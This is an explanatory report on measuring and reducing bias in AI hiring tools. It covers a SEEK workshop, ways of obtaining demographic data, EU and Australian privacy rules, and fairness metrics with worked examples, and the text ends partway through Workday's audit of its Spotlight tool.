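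They recommended that SEEK look beyond gender when monitoring who sees the badge, and include minority applicants such as First Nations candidates. They also suggested surveying minority groups about how they view job applications and how confident they feel about applying. SEEK could run a survey fairly easily, but the extra monitoring would require the data that participants had just said was missing.

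One concern was that SEEK evaluated the summaries by how closely they matched summaries written by people, so a model could score well by copying human biases. Participants also pointed out that language models struggle to write neutrally in languages with grammatical gender, such as French. And if an automatic check flagged too many advertisements as sensitive, staff would spend a lot of time correcting summaries by hand.

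For the summaries, participants recommended adding more about diversity and inclusion to the model's instructions and training it on synthetic examples of good and bad summaries. Both might improve the writing, but if SEEK continued to use human summaries as the standard, a model that wrote more inclusively than people do could get a lower score. The team would also need a different test, such as asking reviewers whether a summary leaves out anything that would affect someone's decision to apply.

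The researchers then mapped the participants' stories back to the guidelines. This can show a team which guidelines it has overlooked, provided that each story fits its guideline. Bano and colleagues published a similar mapping for the stories they had prepared in advance, and some of the matches are loose. For instance, one guideline covers labelling data and defining user identity, but its only example is about a job seeker who wants the software to favour employers with a good record on gender diversity. A team that counted every guideline with a story as covered would wrongly conclude that it had dealt with labelling.

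### Interviews six months later

About six months after the workshop, the researchers interviewed eight participants by video. They asked whether statements such as "My awareness of D&I in AI principles increased after the workshop" were true or false, and then asked for details.

Six of the eight said their awareness had increased. One valued having time to think about diversity and inclusion, which they rarely had in regular work. Another's team had broadened its idea of fairness when evaluating services. A third remembered having an "aha" moment but not what it was about.

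Only three said they had become better at putting the principles into practice. One team had begun asking users questions about diversity and inclusion that it wouldn't have considered before. Others said they were short of time and often lacked the demographic data to measure effects on minorities. One participant's team struggled to balance the work with business priorities, especially when the work brought in no revenue. Another knew that people had discussed ways to reduce the risks but was unsure how to enforce them. Some colleagues who had to take responsible AI training saw it as a burden. Malik, Bano and Zowghi (2025), in *Diversity and Inclusion in AI*, also describe a gap between principles and practice in their survey of AI practitioners, so SEEK is not unusual.

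None of the eight could recall seeing the notes and recommendations from the workshop. This would be easy to fix, but it makes the method hard to judge, because the stories may have been no use to SEEK's teams or the teams may never have received them.

Seven participants said they would endorse a clear, guided process for applying the guidelines. One proposed training the responsible AI "champion" in each team to start regular project reviews. However, it is easy to support a process that doesn't exist yet, and one participant warned that teams might resist it if they thought it would take too long.

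### How far the evidence goes

The interviews are weak evidence that the workshop worked. Nobody measured awareness beforehand, and a true-or-false statement that something has improved encourages people to agree. Bano and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have wanted to please the researchers. The paper also doesn't report how many people attended, so the eight interviewees could be nearly everyone or a small, unusually interested minority.

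The published questions and results don't fully match either. Interviewers asked whether the workshop had contributed to "real-world improvements" in diversity and inclusion at SEEK. Five of the eight felt it had contributed positively to discussions, which is a much weaker claim, and many participants saw no significant tangible outcomes. Interviewers also asked whether participants' teams had changed their approach, but the paper gives no count of the answers.

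Two of the paper's five authors worked at SEEK, and a third, Zowghi, co-wrote the guidelines, so all three had reasons to want the workshop to look successful. The paper's account of poor follow-through is more credible than its claim about awareness because they had little to gain from reporting it.

Bano and colleagues also did not measure changes in the product, such as by comparing who received badges or what the summaries contained before and after the workshop. SEEK now says it uses bias detection tools and fairness audits, but it is unclear whether the workshop contributed to this. The results come from only one company. According to CSIRO's *D&I in AI*, CSIRO has arranged a similar workshop with the broadcaster ABC and begun working with an insurer. Results from those could show whether SEEK's experience was typical.

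Another limitation is that employees stood in for job seekers. One way to check how well they did is to compare their stories with job seekers' own complaints. In *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment*, He, Deng and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to identify 28,567 posts about fairness on the Reddit forum r/jobs and analysed 970 posts by hand. Job seekers there complained about bias over age, family, nationality and health, all of which appear in some form in the stories by SEEK's staff. But they also complained about bias over hairstyles and where they lived, about employers misjudging their qualifications, and about the imbalance of power between the two sides. The published SEEK stories are mostly requests for more information, partly because they concern summaries, and few of them would require employers to behave differently.

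Employees discussed how the badge might affect someone's decision to apply. Esther complained to SEEK that an employer turned her down after she applied, despite the badge. Hers is only one complaint, but Bano and colleagues report no concerns like it. Some problems are even harder for outsiders to imagine. Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 blind and low-vision job seekers for *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals*. The job seekers reported that AI hiring systems misrepresented their professional identities.

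Involving job seekers takes effort. Munarini's workshop for AI practitioners attracted 14 people. Ten signed up for one of the sessions for young people who might face discrimination in hiring, but only one was there at the start, and four eventually took part. Participants were unpaid, and Munarini had chosen not to collect contact details, so she couldn't send reminders. A recruitment platform can afford to pay job seekers and already has their contact details. It could invite a few to write stories alongside its staff, and ask a larger number to comment on the results.

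### Rewriting a story as a testable requirement

Munarini's participants wrote their proposals in the form "A [person/role] should [action]", for example that an HR manager should review rejected applications flagged by the system. Naming who has to act improves on a user story, which only identifies who wants something. A team also needs a measure, a threshold and a date to know whether that person has succeeded.

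The immigrant's story about visa conditions is good to rewrite because a team can test it without knowing anything about individual job seekers. SEEK doesn't control whether an employer mentions visas, so the requirement should cover only whether the summary accurately reflects the advertisement. The details in this table are invented.

| Part of the requirement | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reason | Immigrants can skip jobs that their visa doesn't allow |
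| Behaviour | If the advertisement states a condition on visas or the right to work, the summary states it correctly. If not, the summary doesn't add one |
| Measure | Two reviewers compare summaries with the original text for 400 advertisements that state a condition and 400 that don't |
| Threshold | At least 390 of the first 400 summaries state the condition correctly, and at most 2 of the other 400 add one |
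| Owner | The product owner for advertisement summaries |
| Date | March 31, 2027, and before any later change to the model or its instructions |

The threshold is 390 correct summaries out of 400, on the assumption that the team wants at least 95% of all such summaries to be correct. A score of 380 is exactly 95%, but a tool with a true rate of 93% could reach that score by luck. A score of 390 makes it very likely that the true rate is above 95%. The limit on added conditions is stricter because an invented condition could put an immigrant off a job she was allowed to take, while a missing one means a few minutes of reading for her.

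Passing this test would show that the summaries are accurate about visas, but not that more immigrants apply for suitable jobs. SEEK could find that out only by asking applicants about themselves or running a separate study. The team should agree in advance what to do if the summaries fail. For example, the product owner could show the employer's own sentence about visas next to the summary until the model passes.

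## Obtaining demographic data without misusing it

SEEK can check whether its summaries are accurate about visas without any personal data, but it can't test whether First Nations job seekers get the badge as often as others unless it knows which job seekers are First Nations. SEEK's staff complained at the workshop that they lacked this data. A platform that knows applicants' ethnicity can check its software for bias, but an employer with the same information could use it to discriminate.

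Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools. Its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* describes one supplier that inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity from their names and profiles. The supplier let recruiters use the results to filter people in or out of a list of suggested candidates, rather than using them to reduce bias.

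A platform has five main sources of data. The table compares them for a test of whether the badge treats ethnic groups equally.

| Source | Accuracy | Cost | Consent | Who it misses | How errors distort the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking users | High for those who answer | Low | Yes | People who ignore or distrust the question | Rates describe only the people who answered |
| Paid research panel | High for panel members | Rises with each person | Yes | People who don't join panels | Panel members may not behave like real job seekers |
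| Donated CVs | High when donated, then they date | High for the number of CVs | Yes | People the campaign doesn't reach | Artificial CVs based on them can copy any imbalance |
| Test applications | Exact, because the team sets the attribute | Low | Not needed | People whose disadvantage comes from their whole career history | Can miss a real gap |
| Inference from names and addresses | Poor for individuals, better for large groups | Low, or high with strong privacy protection | Usually none | Small groups, and attributes that names don't reveal | Usually makes gaps look smaller |

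### Asking job seekers

Only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey, according to Osoba, He and colleagues (2026), in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*. Among those who did, 34.6% of White members and 33.4% of Black members held senior jobs, compared with LinkedIn's estimates of 23.3% and 21.9% for a random sample of US members. The survey figures were about 11 points higher for both groups, so the gap between the groups was almost the same. This was partly luck, because the survey would have hidden part of the gap if Black members who had struggled to find work had been especially unwilling to answer.

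LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically. The corrected results showed the direction of bias correctly but did not reliably show its size. LinkedIn would also have had to redo the adjustment for every system it tested.

People may be more willing to answer demographic questions when they know their answers can't affect their application. The ICO suggests an optional survey after recruitment has finished. One supplier of game-based assessments surveyed candidates after they played, and tested its software separately on those who hadn't answered. A job platform could compare badge rates for people who answered and people who didn't. A large difference would show that the people who answered aren't typical, and the comparison needs no extra personal data.

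Alternatively, the platform could pay a research company to find people who will state their ethnicity and share their CVs. This is a good way to reach a small group, because the company can recruit more people from that group. At a hypothetical price of A$50 each, 800 people would cost A$40,000. Such a panel is more suitable for the badge than for a personalised feed, because the feed also depends on earlier searches, which panel members may never have made.

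### Donated CVs

The EU project FINDHR asked people to donate their CVs for research on discrimination in hiring. *Data Donation* (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, 2025) describes the campaign, which was open to adults in the European Economic Area and Switzerland who had a job or were looking for one. Donors removed their names, contact details and photographs before uploading a CV, and anyone without a CV could type in their work history. Donors could then answer or decline questions about their age, gender, sexual orientation, religion, ethnicity and disability.

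The form's two ethnicity questions asked donors whether other people see them as "foreign" or not "white" in the country where they live, and whether they identify with an ethnic minority. A job platform could usefully ask both, since an employer who discriminates is reacting to how an applicant appears to them, which may differ from how she describes herself.

About 1,100 people donated CVs, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Project "FINDHR"*. The project used them as models for 1,730 artificial CVs, described in *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (2025), so that other researchers can test hiring software without handling real people's data. This took a lot of work for a fairly small dataset. Specialists in discrimination reviewed the questions, and a university ethics board approved the plan only after two rounds of revisions. The forms were available only in English,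 Spanish, Catalan and German, so job seekers who read none of these languages would have had trouble taking part.

SEEK already has millions of CVs and mainly lacks data on candidates' ethnicity. Donated CVs would be more useful for testing a model before launch, or for a new company that has no users yet.

### Test applications

A team can avoid asking anyone for demographic data by inventing applicants, as Gao and colleagues did. To test the badge, a team could make two copies of a CV, add membership of a First Nations professional network to one and of a similar general network to the other, and run both through the model for thousands of advertisements. Any consistent difference in the results would have to come from the membership line. The team should use a private copy of the model, because sending invented applications to real employers would waste their time and contaminate the shortlisting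 data that future models learn from.

This method can miss unequal results among real applicants. Suppose many First Nations applicants have worked for community organisations whose job titles the model doesn't recognise. They would get fewer badges, but two CVs with the same work history would score the same. The supplier that let recruiters filter by ethnicity had hired an outside organisation to test its search tool, using only artificial data. The ICO told the supplier to test for discrimination with "accurate and adequate information".

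### Inferring ethnicity from names and addresses

Organisations in US healthcare and lending have long estimated race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two census figures: the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, and the share of each group's members who live in a given area. For each group, the method multiplies the two figures, then divides by the total for all groups:

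Pr(group | surname, area) = Pr(group | surname) × Pr(area | group) ÷ the sum of this product over all groups

Here is an invented example with three groups. Of people with a job seeker's surname, 60% are White, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups. Her area has 1 in every 10,000 White Americans, 4 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 2 in every 10,000 others. Multiplying 60%, 30% and 10% by 1, 4 and 2 gives 0.6, 1.2 and 0.2. Dividing each result by their total, 2, gives a 30% chance that she is White, a 60% chance that she is Black and a 10% chance that she belongs to another group.

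A careful team then counts 0.6 of her result towards the Black average, 0.3 towards the White average and 0.1 towards the rest, instead of labelling her as Black. But this usually makes gaps between groups look smaller than they are. Suppose 30% of one group and 20% of another get the badge. Half of all job seekers have an 80% probability of belonging to the first group, and the other half have a 20% probability. Even if these probabilities are correct and only group membership affects who gets the badge, the method gives rates of 26.8% and 23.2%, a gap of 3.6 percentage points instead of 10.

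Errors can occasionally exaggerate a gap too. Census tables describe the whole population, not the members of a job platform. If the platform's Black members live in wealthy, mostly White suburbs more often than the tables imply, the Black average will give those suburbs too little weight. It will then be too low if people there get more badges.

Several suppliers that the ICO audited inferred candidates' gender and ethnicity, often from names alone. They generally couldn't show that the results were accurate enough to reveal bias. They could estimate only broad categories, such as "white", "black" and "Asian", and they had no way to infer disability. Candidates often didn't know their characteristics were being inferred. The ICO told these companies not to use inference as a substitute for collecting accurate information lawfully.

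### LinkedIn's method

LinkedIn combines BISG with its survey answers and uses encryption to keep the estimates from being linked to named members. Its responsible AI team holds the ethnicity data, and the product team holds the results of the system being tested. The procedure Osoba and colleagues describe works roughly as follows.

1. The responsible AI team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers to a different ethnic group, so that nobody who uncovers an answer can be sure it is genuine.
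2. The team combines the answers with BISG estimates. If a probability is above 82.5%, the team lowers it by a small random amount and adjusts the others. Otherwise, near-certain values would reveal who had answered the survey.
3. The team encrypts the member IDs and probabilities, sends them to the product team and deletes its readable copy. The product team adds a second layer of encryption to the IDs, shuffles the rows and sends them back.
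4. The product team encrypts its own member IDs and results and sends them over. The responsible AI team adds its layer to these IDs. The order of the layers doesn't matter, so each member now has the same scrambled ID in both tables. The team matches the rows and deletes the IDs.
5. The team decrypts the probabilities, which it can no longer connect to anyone, and uses them to weight the results. It never sees the results themselves, because additive homomorphic encryption lets it add up encrypted numbers and multiply them by known ones without decrypting them.
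6. The product team decrypts only the totals and works out each group's average. The teams repeat the calculation on 1,000 random resamples of the rows to see how much the averages vary by chance.

On artificial data with known answers, the encrypted arithmetic was correct to within 0.0003. But the system was expensive to build, since testing it cost at least ten times as much as testing a comparable system run by one team. A smaller platform might do better to spend the money on getting more people to answer a survey.

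For a system that ranks members, LinkedIn reported no significant sign of unfair placement in the top six positions for Black, Hispanic and Native American members, whom it combined into one group. It also reported that the quality of recommendations from a system that suggests jobs didn't differ significantly among six ethnic groups.

These results are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. Inference tends to shrink measured gaps, as in the badge example, and LinkedIn's margins of error don't include mistakes in the ethnicity estimates. LinkedIn also uses a lenient test, counting a difference as evidence of bias only if the groups' confidence intervals don't overlap. Hypothetical rates of 20% and 23.5%, each with a margin of two points, would pass this test even though the difference between them is statistically significant. Every group in the recommendation test also scored below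 80% of the average for the full test data, so the people measured can't have been typical. Osoba and colleagues think this is probably because LinkedIn had to leave out members abroad and in some US states.

### Objections to inferring identity

The most basic objection is about consent, since LinkedIn estimates the ethnicity of members who may have chosen not to state it. Some of the 94% who haven't stated their ethnicity probably never saw the survey, but others may have decided not to answer. LinkedIn responds that it never assigns anyone to a single group, deletes the estimates after each test, and couldn't otherwise detect racial bias. These points address worries about leaks better than they address the objection of a member who doesn't want a company to guess her race. The two teams also work for the same employer, so members have to trust LinkedIn not to order the teams to share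 their data. Airbnb and Meta involve outside organisations in their measurements, which may reduce this problem.

The categories can also be wrong. The US standard that LinkedIn used had no separate category for people of Middle Eastern descent. The government added one in 2024, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to adopt it. European countries don't share a standard, and a platform there might need to know about Roma descent, religion or migration. In Australia, many First Nations people have English surnames, so a method based on surnames would give SEEK little information about one of the groups its staff most wanted to monitor.

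### The rules in the European Union

European law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation but not sex or age. So a platform can usually check for sex or age bias under ordinary data protection rules.

For the special categories, the AI Act now has a separate permission, Article 4a, which replaced an earlier and narrower one. It comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It allows providers of high-risk AI, which includes most software for screening applicants, to use such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They have to meet six conditions on top of general data protection law:

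- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people who are bound to confidentiality can see the data, and the provider documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
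- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data wouldn't do.

Test applications are a sensible starting point under the first condition, because a platform that has tried them can explain what they missed. The ban on access by other parties could make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Since the provider has to delete the data after fixing a problem, it may need to ask people for it again when it next changes the model.

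The earlier permission covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers employers that use these systems, and providers and users of other AI, if the suspected bias could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The same six conditions apply, and this extension doesn't require anyone to test for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies urged lawmakers to keep the strict necessity requirement, according to the National Law Review, and the final text includes it.

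### The rules in Australia

Australia has no equivalent permission. Under its Privacy Act, a company needs consent to collect sensitive information, which includes ethnicity and health, and the information must be reasonably necessary for its work. There are exceptions, such as for legal claims and serious threats to safety, but the privacy regulator's guidance, OAIC's *Chapter 3 APP 3 Collection of solicited personal information*, lists none for bias testing. OAIC's *Can personal information be used to develop or train a generative AI* notes that a company also cannot rely on a general exception for improving its business.

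Inferring ethnicity doesn't avoid the need for consent, because the OAIC treats inferring personal information as collecting it, even if the company keeps it for only a few milliseconds. LinkedIn would therefore still need consent in Australia even though it deletes its estimates. A platform that has to ask for consent might as well ask for the person's ethnicity.

Consent has to be informed, voluntary, current and specific, so a line in a privacy policy isn't enough. "Reasonably necessary" means more than useful. The OAIC has ruled against a rental platform that asked applicants for their gender and visa expiry date, and it says that collecting information from every job applicant may be excessive if only shortlisted applicants need to provide it. A recruitment platform can better justify collecting demographic data if it can name the feature it will test, explain why test applications aren't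 enough, and say when it will delete the answers. According to the OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products*, reusing diversity data collected for another purpose generally requires consent, unless people would reasonably expect the new use and it relates directly to the original purpose.

The law firm Mallesons points out that the OAIC's May 2026 guidance on collection doesn't bind the courts. The OAIC's position that collection has to be proportionate rests partly on a decision that a tribunal is reviewing, as it acknowledges.

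### What forty answers can show

In a hypothetical example, SEEK asks for consent, 40 First Nations applicants take part, and 10 of them (25%) get the badge. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the number of people. Here the margin is 13.4 points, so the interval runs from about 12% to 38%. If 35% of other applicants get the badge, the team can't tell whether First Nations applicants are at a real disadvantage.

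For a margin of three percentage points, the team would need 1.96² × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 0.03², or about 800 people. If 4% of those who answer are First Nations, 20,000 people would have to answer to reach that number. Showing each of the 40 people 20 advertisements would not be equivalent to testing 800 people, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. Even 800 people could give a misleading rate if those who agree to take part differ from those who don't.

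Forty people are still enough to reveal a very large gap. If 60% of other applicants got the badge, a rate of 25% among the 40 would be strong evidence of a problem. If the gap is smaller, the team should report the whole interval and not conclude that there is no difference. It could also add new participants each month if the model stays the same, though at 40 a month it would take 20 months to reach 800.

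The team can learn more quickly by reviewing the 30 First Nations applicants who didn't get the badge, if their consent covers this. A recruiter who doesn't know anyone's ethnicity or badge result could judge whether these applicants, and 30 other applicants without a badge, suited the job. If six of the First Nations applicants turned out to be well qualified but had trained with a provider that the model doesn't recognise, the team could test CVs that differ only in the training provider, and fix the model without waiting for another 760 people.

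## Measuring whether groups get different results

Once a platform knows the ethnicity of enough job seekers, it can compare how often each group gets a favourable result. The answer depends on whom the team counts and which measure it uses. This section uses an invented example in which 1,000 job seekers from group A and 200 from group B agree to join a test of SEEK's badge. The model gives the badge to 300 people in group A and 46 in group B.

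### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable result, which is 30% for group A and 23% for group B. Dividing group B's rate by that of the highest group, here group A, gives an impact ratio of 0.23 ÷ 0.30, or 0.77. The badge's ratio is below the 0.8 threshold in the US guidelines, known as the four-fifths rule.

It only just does. Two more badges for group B would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80, so the team also needs to know whether chance could explain the gap. Bommasani and colleagues counted a gap as adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, with a z of at least 1.96:

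z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, and p is the rate for both groups combined, which is 346 ÷ 1,200, or 28.8%. This gives a z of 0.07 ÷ 0.0351, or 1.99. If one more person in group B had got the badge, z would have been 1.85 and the difference would not have been significant.

The ratio measures how large a gap is, and z measures how unlikely it would be if the model treated the groups alike. A team that uses only one can misjudge a gap. If five of ten people in one group get the badge and three of ten in another, the ratio is 0.6, but a gap like that often happens by chance. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 45% give an acceptable ratio of 0.9, but a gap that size would almost never happen by chance.

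The ratio also depends on which result the team counts. Suppose SEEK's compulsory questions send 2% of one group and 10% of another to "Not suitable". Then 98% and 90% get through, a ratio of 0.92. That looks acceptable, but people in the second group are five times as likely to be filtered out. For a feature that rejects only a few people, the team should compare rejection rates as well.

The agency that enforces the four-fifths rule has called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025), and it was never the legal definition of discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticises computer scientists for confusing the rule with that definition, since a US discrimination case starts with a statistical test suited to its facts and then moves on to the employer's defences. The rule's future is also in doubt because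 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law. A platform can still treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate.

### Who counts as qualified

Now suppose that 400 people in group A and 60 in group B are qualified for the jobs they looked at, and that 280 and 42 of them got the badge. That is 70% of the qualified people in each group, so the badge meets the condition of equal opportunity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) expresses this as a difference, which should be zero:

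Equal opportunity difference = Pr(badge | qualified, group B) − Pr(badge | qualified, group A)

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 46 of 200 (23%) | Impact ratio 0.77 |
| Share who are qualified | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 points apart |
| Badge rate among the qualified | 280 of 400 (70%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | Difference of zero |
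| Badge rate among the unqualified | 20 of 600 (3.3%) | 4 of 140 (2.9%) | Nearly equal |
| Share of badge holders who are qualified | 280 of 300 (93%) | 42 of 46 (91%) | Nearly equal |

The impact ratio and the equal opportunity difference give different results because a smaller share of group B is qualified. The impact ratio compares everyone in the two groups, so it reflects that gap, while the equal opportunity difference compares only qualified people. A team that trusts the qualification figures would conclude that the badge works equally well for both groups.

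Those figures may be wrong, though. Suppose another 20 people in group B are qualified, but whoever labelled the data didn't recognise their overseas certificates. None of them got the badge. Group B then has 80 qualified people, 40% of the group, as in group A. Only 42 of the 80 got the badge, which is 52.5%, compared with 70% in group A. With the labels corrected, the gap is 17.5 percentage points instead of zero.

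A platform rarely has a direct record of who is qualified. As a substitute, SEEK could most easily use whether an employer shortlisted the person, which is also what its model learned to predict. If employers overlook good candidates from group B, those people will count as unqualified, and a model that copies the employers will pass the test. Shortlisting data also exist only for people who applied. Someone who saw no badge and gave up would not be counted, even though she is the person it is most important to include.

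A blind review by recruiters can also check the label if it covers a random sample of the people marked as unqualified in each group. This costs more than reusing old shortlists, but without such a check, a finding of equal opportunity shows little more than that the model's results match past employers' decisions.

### Exposure and skew in ranked lists

Everyone either gets the badge or doesn't, but in a ranked list employers can technically see every applicant. Every group's selection rate would therefore be 100%, so researchers instead measure who appears near the top.

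Skew compares a group's share of the top results with its share of the pool:

Skew = ln(group's share of the top k results ÷ group's share of the pool)

A skew of zero means the group appears in proportion, and a negative skew means it is underrepresented. Suppose all 1,200 people apply for one popular job and the first 50 in the list include six from group B, or 12%. Group B makes up 16.7% of all applicants, so its skew is ln(0.12 ÷ 0.167), or −0.33. But it makes up only 13% of qualified applicants, and against that share its skew is −0.08, which is close to proportional. The team again has to decide whether to trust the label that marks applicants as qualified.

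Skew takes no account of the order within the top results. Imagine a list whose first ten places go to five men followed by five women, when half of the pool are women. The skew for the top ten is zero, but an employer who stops after five applications will see only men. Exposure deals with this by giving more weight to higher positions. A common formula is:

Exposure of a group = the average, over its members, of 1 ÷ log₂(1 + position)

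First place gets a weight of 1, third place 0.5 and seventh place 0.33. In the list of ten, the men average 0.59 and the women 0.32, so the average woman gets about 54% as much exposure as the average man. These weights are a guess about how quickly employers lose interest. SEEK could replace them with the share of employers who open the application at each position. That share would probably differ between a job with 12 applicants and one with 500.

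Neither measure accounts for how closely matched the applicants were. Putting all the men first would be hard to defend if the ten candidates had nearly identical scores, but it might be reasonable if the men were clearly better qualified. Skew also becomes minus infinity when nobody from a group reaches the top, so a team should publish the plain counts next to it.

### LinkedIn's division of responsibility

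Even if the labels are right, a platform has to decide whether to do anything about the smaller share of qualified people in group B. LinkedIn splits this decision between two teams. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) defines AI fairness as "Equal AI Treatment + Product Equity". The engineers who build a model are responsible for making it treat everyone equally. The wider product team looks for barriers that affect some groups more than others and changes the product to reduce them.

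Equal treatment depends on what the model does. If it allocates something scarce, such as places in a recruiter's search results, LinkedIn requires predictive parity, meaning that people with the same score go on to succeed at the same rate in every group:

Pr(success | score, group A) = Pr(success | score, group B)

If nothing is scarce, as when members browse job recommendations, LinkedIn checks that the service meets a minimum standard of quality for each group. The badge probably falls into this category, since giving it to one person doesn't stop anyone else from getting one.

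Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues give the example of a recruiter whose search returns 80 men and 20 women. If women make up 20% of the people qualified for the job, the model has treated men and women equally and the engineers' work is done. The product team might still tell the recruiter that women are underrepresented and suggest other relevant skills to search for.

When LinkedIn tested the feature that recommends similar profiles, it found that the model didn't treat men and women equally. Among people with the same score, women's profiles led to more new connections than men's, so the model was underrating women. LinkedIn tried several fixes that didn't use gender, and the best reduced the 13.3-point gap by only 2.6 points. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in offline tests. In a live trial, the adjusted model also increased clicks and other actions on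 profiles by 2%.

The best argument for the division is that an engineer tuning a model can't be expected to know why few women work in a profession, and shouldn't settle a contested question of justice by changing a parameter. A correction hidden in a model can also outlast the conditions that justified it, because models change and nobody may be monitoring that part. When the duties are separate, the engineer has a standard to meet, and the company has to make any further intervention openly.

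But choosing predictive parity means favoring one kind of fairness over another. When groups have different shares of qualified members, an imperfect model generally can't have both equal error rates and equal predictive value. In the badge example, 93% of group A's badge holders and 91% of group B's are qualified. If 3.3% of unqualified people in each group got the badge, the error rates would match, but the qualified share of group B's badge holders would fall to 90%. LinkedIn has made this trade-off as a company, so its engineers don't have to.

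Predictive parity also inherits any flaws in the measure of success. If success means a reply from a recruiter, and recruiters ignore some qualified women, an accurate model has to give those women lower scores. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues accept that their approach can preserve the status quo. They are particularly concerned about groups that have rarely used the site, because a model with little data about a group may score everyone in it near zero. They propose setting aside some sessions, for example 5%, to show promising people about whom the model has little data, and then training the model on the results.

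That remedy belongs to product equity, which the paper leaves largely for future work. A company could complete the engineering half, announce that its AI treats everyone equally, and never start on product equity. Dividing the work this way makes sense if product equity also has an owner, a measure and a deadline, but otherwise it mostly protects the engineers from blame.

### Intersecting groups

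A product can pass a test by sex and look only slightly unfair by ethnicity while treating people of one particular sex and ethnicity very badly. Suppose each group in the badge example is half women, and the badges go out as follows.

| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 150 of 500 (30%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |
| Group B | 14 of 100 (14%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 46 of 200 (23%) |
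| All | 164 of 600 (27%) | 182 of 600 (30%) | 346 of 1,200 (29%) |

The impact ratio is 0.90 for women, which looks fine, and still 0.77 for group B. But women in group B get the badge less than half as often as men in group B, a ratio of 0.44. Men in group B get it slightly more often than men or women in group A, so a remedy aimed at all of group B would help many people who don't need it.

New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and has auditors test combinations of race and sex. PwC's *Independent bias audit* (2026) lists seven racial and ethnic categories and two sexes, which makes 14 combinations. In the 116 audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, every impact ratio below 0.8 came from a comparison by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone.

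Dividing people into smaller groups soon leaves too few in each group to measure. New York lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and auditors often publish no ratios for Native Hawaiians, Pacific Islanders, American Indians and Alaska Natives. If SEEK applied the same rule to a sample that was 3% First Nations, split evenly by sex, it could report on First Nations people as a whole but leave out First Nations women and men as separate groups, because each would be only 1.5% of the sample. It would do better to publish the counts for these groups, show how wide the margin of error is, and use test applications to look for specific causes.

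Audits can also leave out whole characteristics, as New York's categories do with age and disability.

### Repeated testing

A team that tests many groups and features will eventually find a gap that isn't real. If a team tests 20 fair features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If it tests one fair feature every month for a year, using new data each time, the chance is 46%.

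Bommasani and colleagues dealt with this using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results a team flags. It uses p-values, each of which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Suppose a team tests five features and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.046 and 0.30, the fourth being the badge. The team compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It then finds the last p-value within its limit, here 0.028, and flags that feature and all those with smaller values. The badge's p-value is above its limit of 0.04, so its gap, which was barely significant on its own, is not flagged.

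For pymetrics, the vendor of game-based assessments, the correction reduced the share of positions showing adverse impact against Black applicants from 17.6% to 10.6%, and against Hispanic applicants from 6.1% to 0.8%. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

A company could misuse the correction by testing dozens of harmless features alongside a doubtful one, which makes the doubtful one harder to flag. It shouldn't treat a feature as fair just because the corrected test didn't flag it. A false alarm takes the team a few days to check, while a missed problem may do much more harm to job seekers, so it is sensible to look more closely at any feature the uncorrected test flags.

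Repeating a test can also make a system look fairer than it is, because an auditor might try several periods, cut-off scores or versions of a model and publish only the one with the best ratios. Gerchick and colleagues call this "discrimination-hacking". A platform can guard against it by writing down the data, groups and thresholds before anyone sees the results, and by publishing every test it ran.

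### Workday's audit of Spotlight

Workday, which sells personnel software to employers, published an audit of its HiredScore Spotlight tool, which grades candidates from A to D by how closely their reported qualifications match a job's requirements. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* (2026) summarises the tests, which Secretariat, an outside firm, completed on March 20, 2026. Secretariat found "no evidence of disparate impact" in the impact ratios.

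Secretariat used applications to Workday itself, submitted between September 2025 and February 2026 by US residents seeking jobs in the New York City area. It included only the five job profiles with the most applications, and only profiles with enough applicants from each group for a meaningful comparison. It left out people who hadn't given their gender or race, or had given conflicting answers in different applications.

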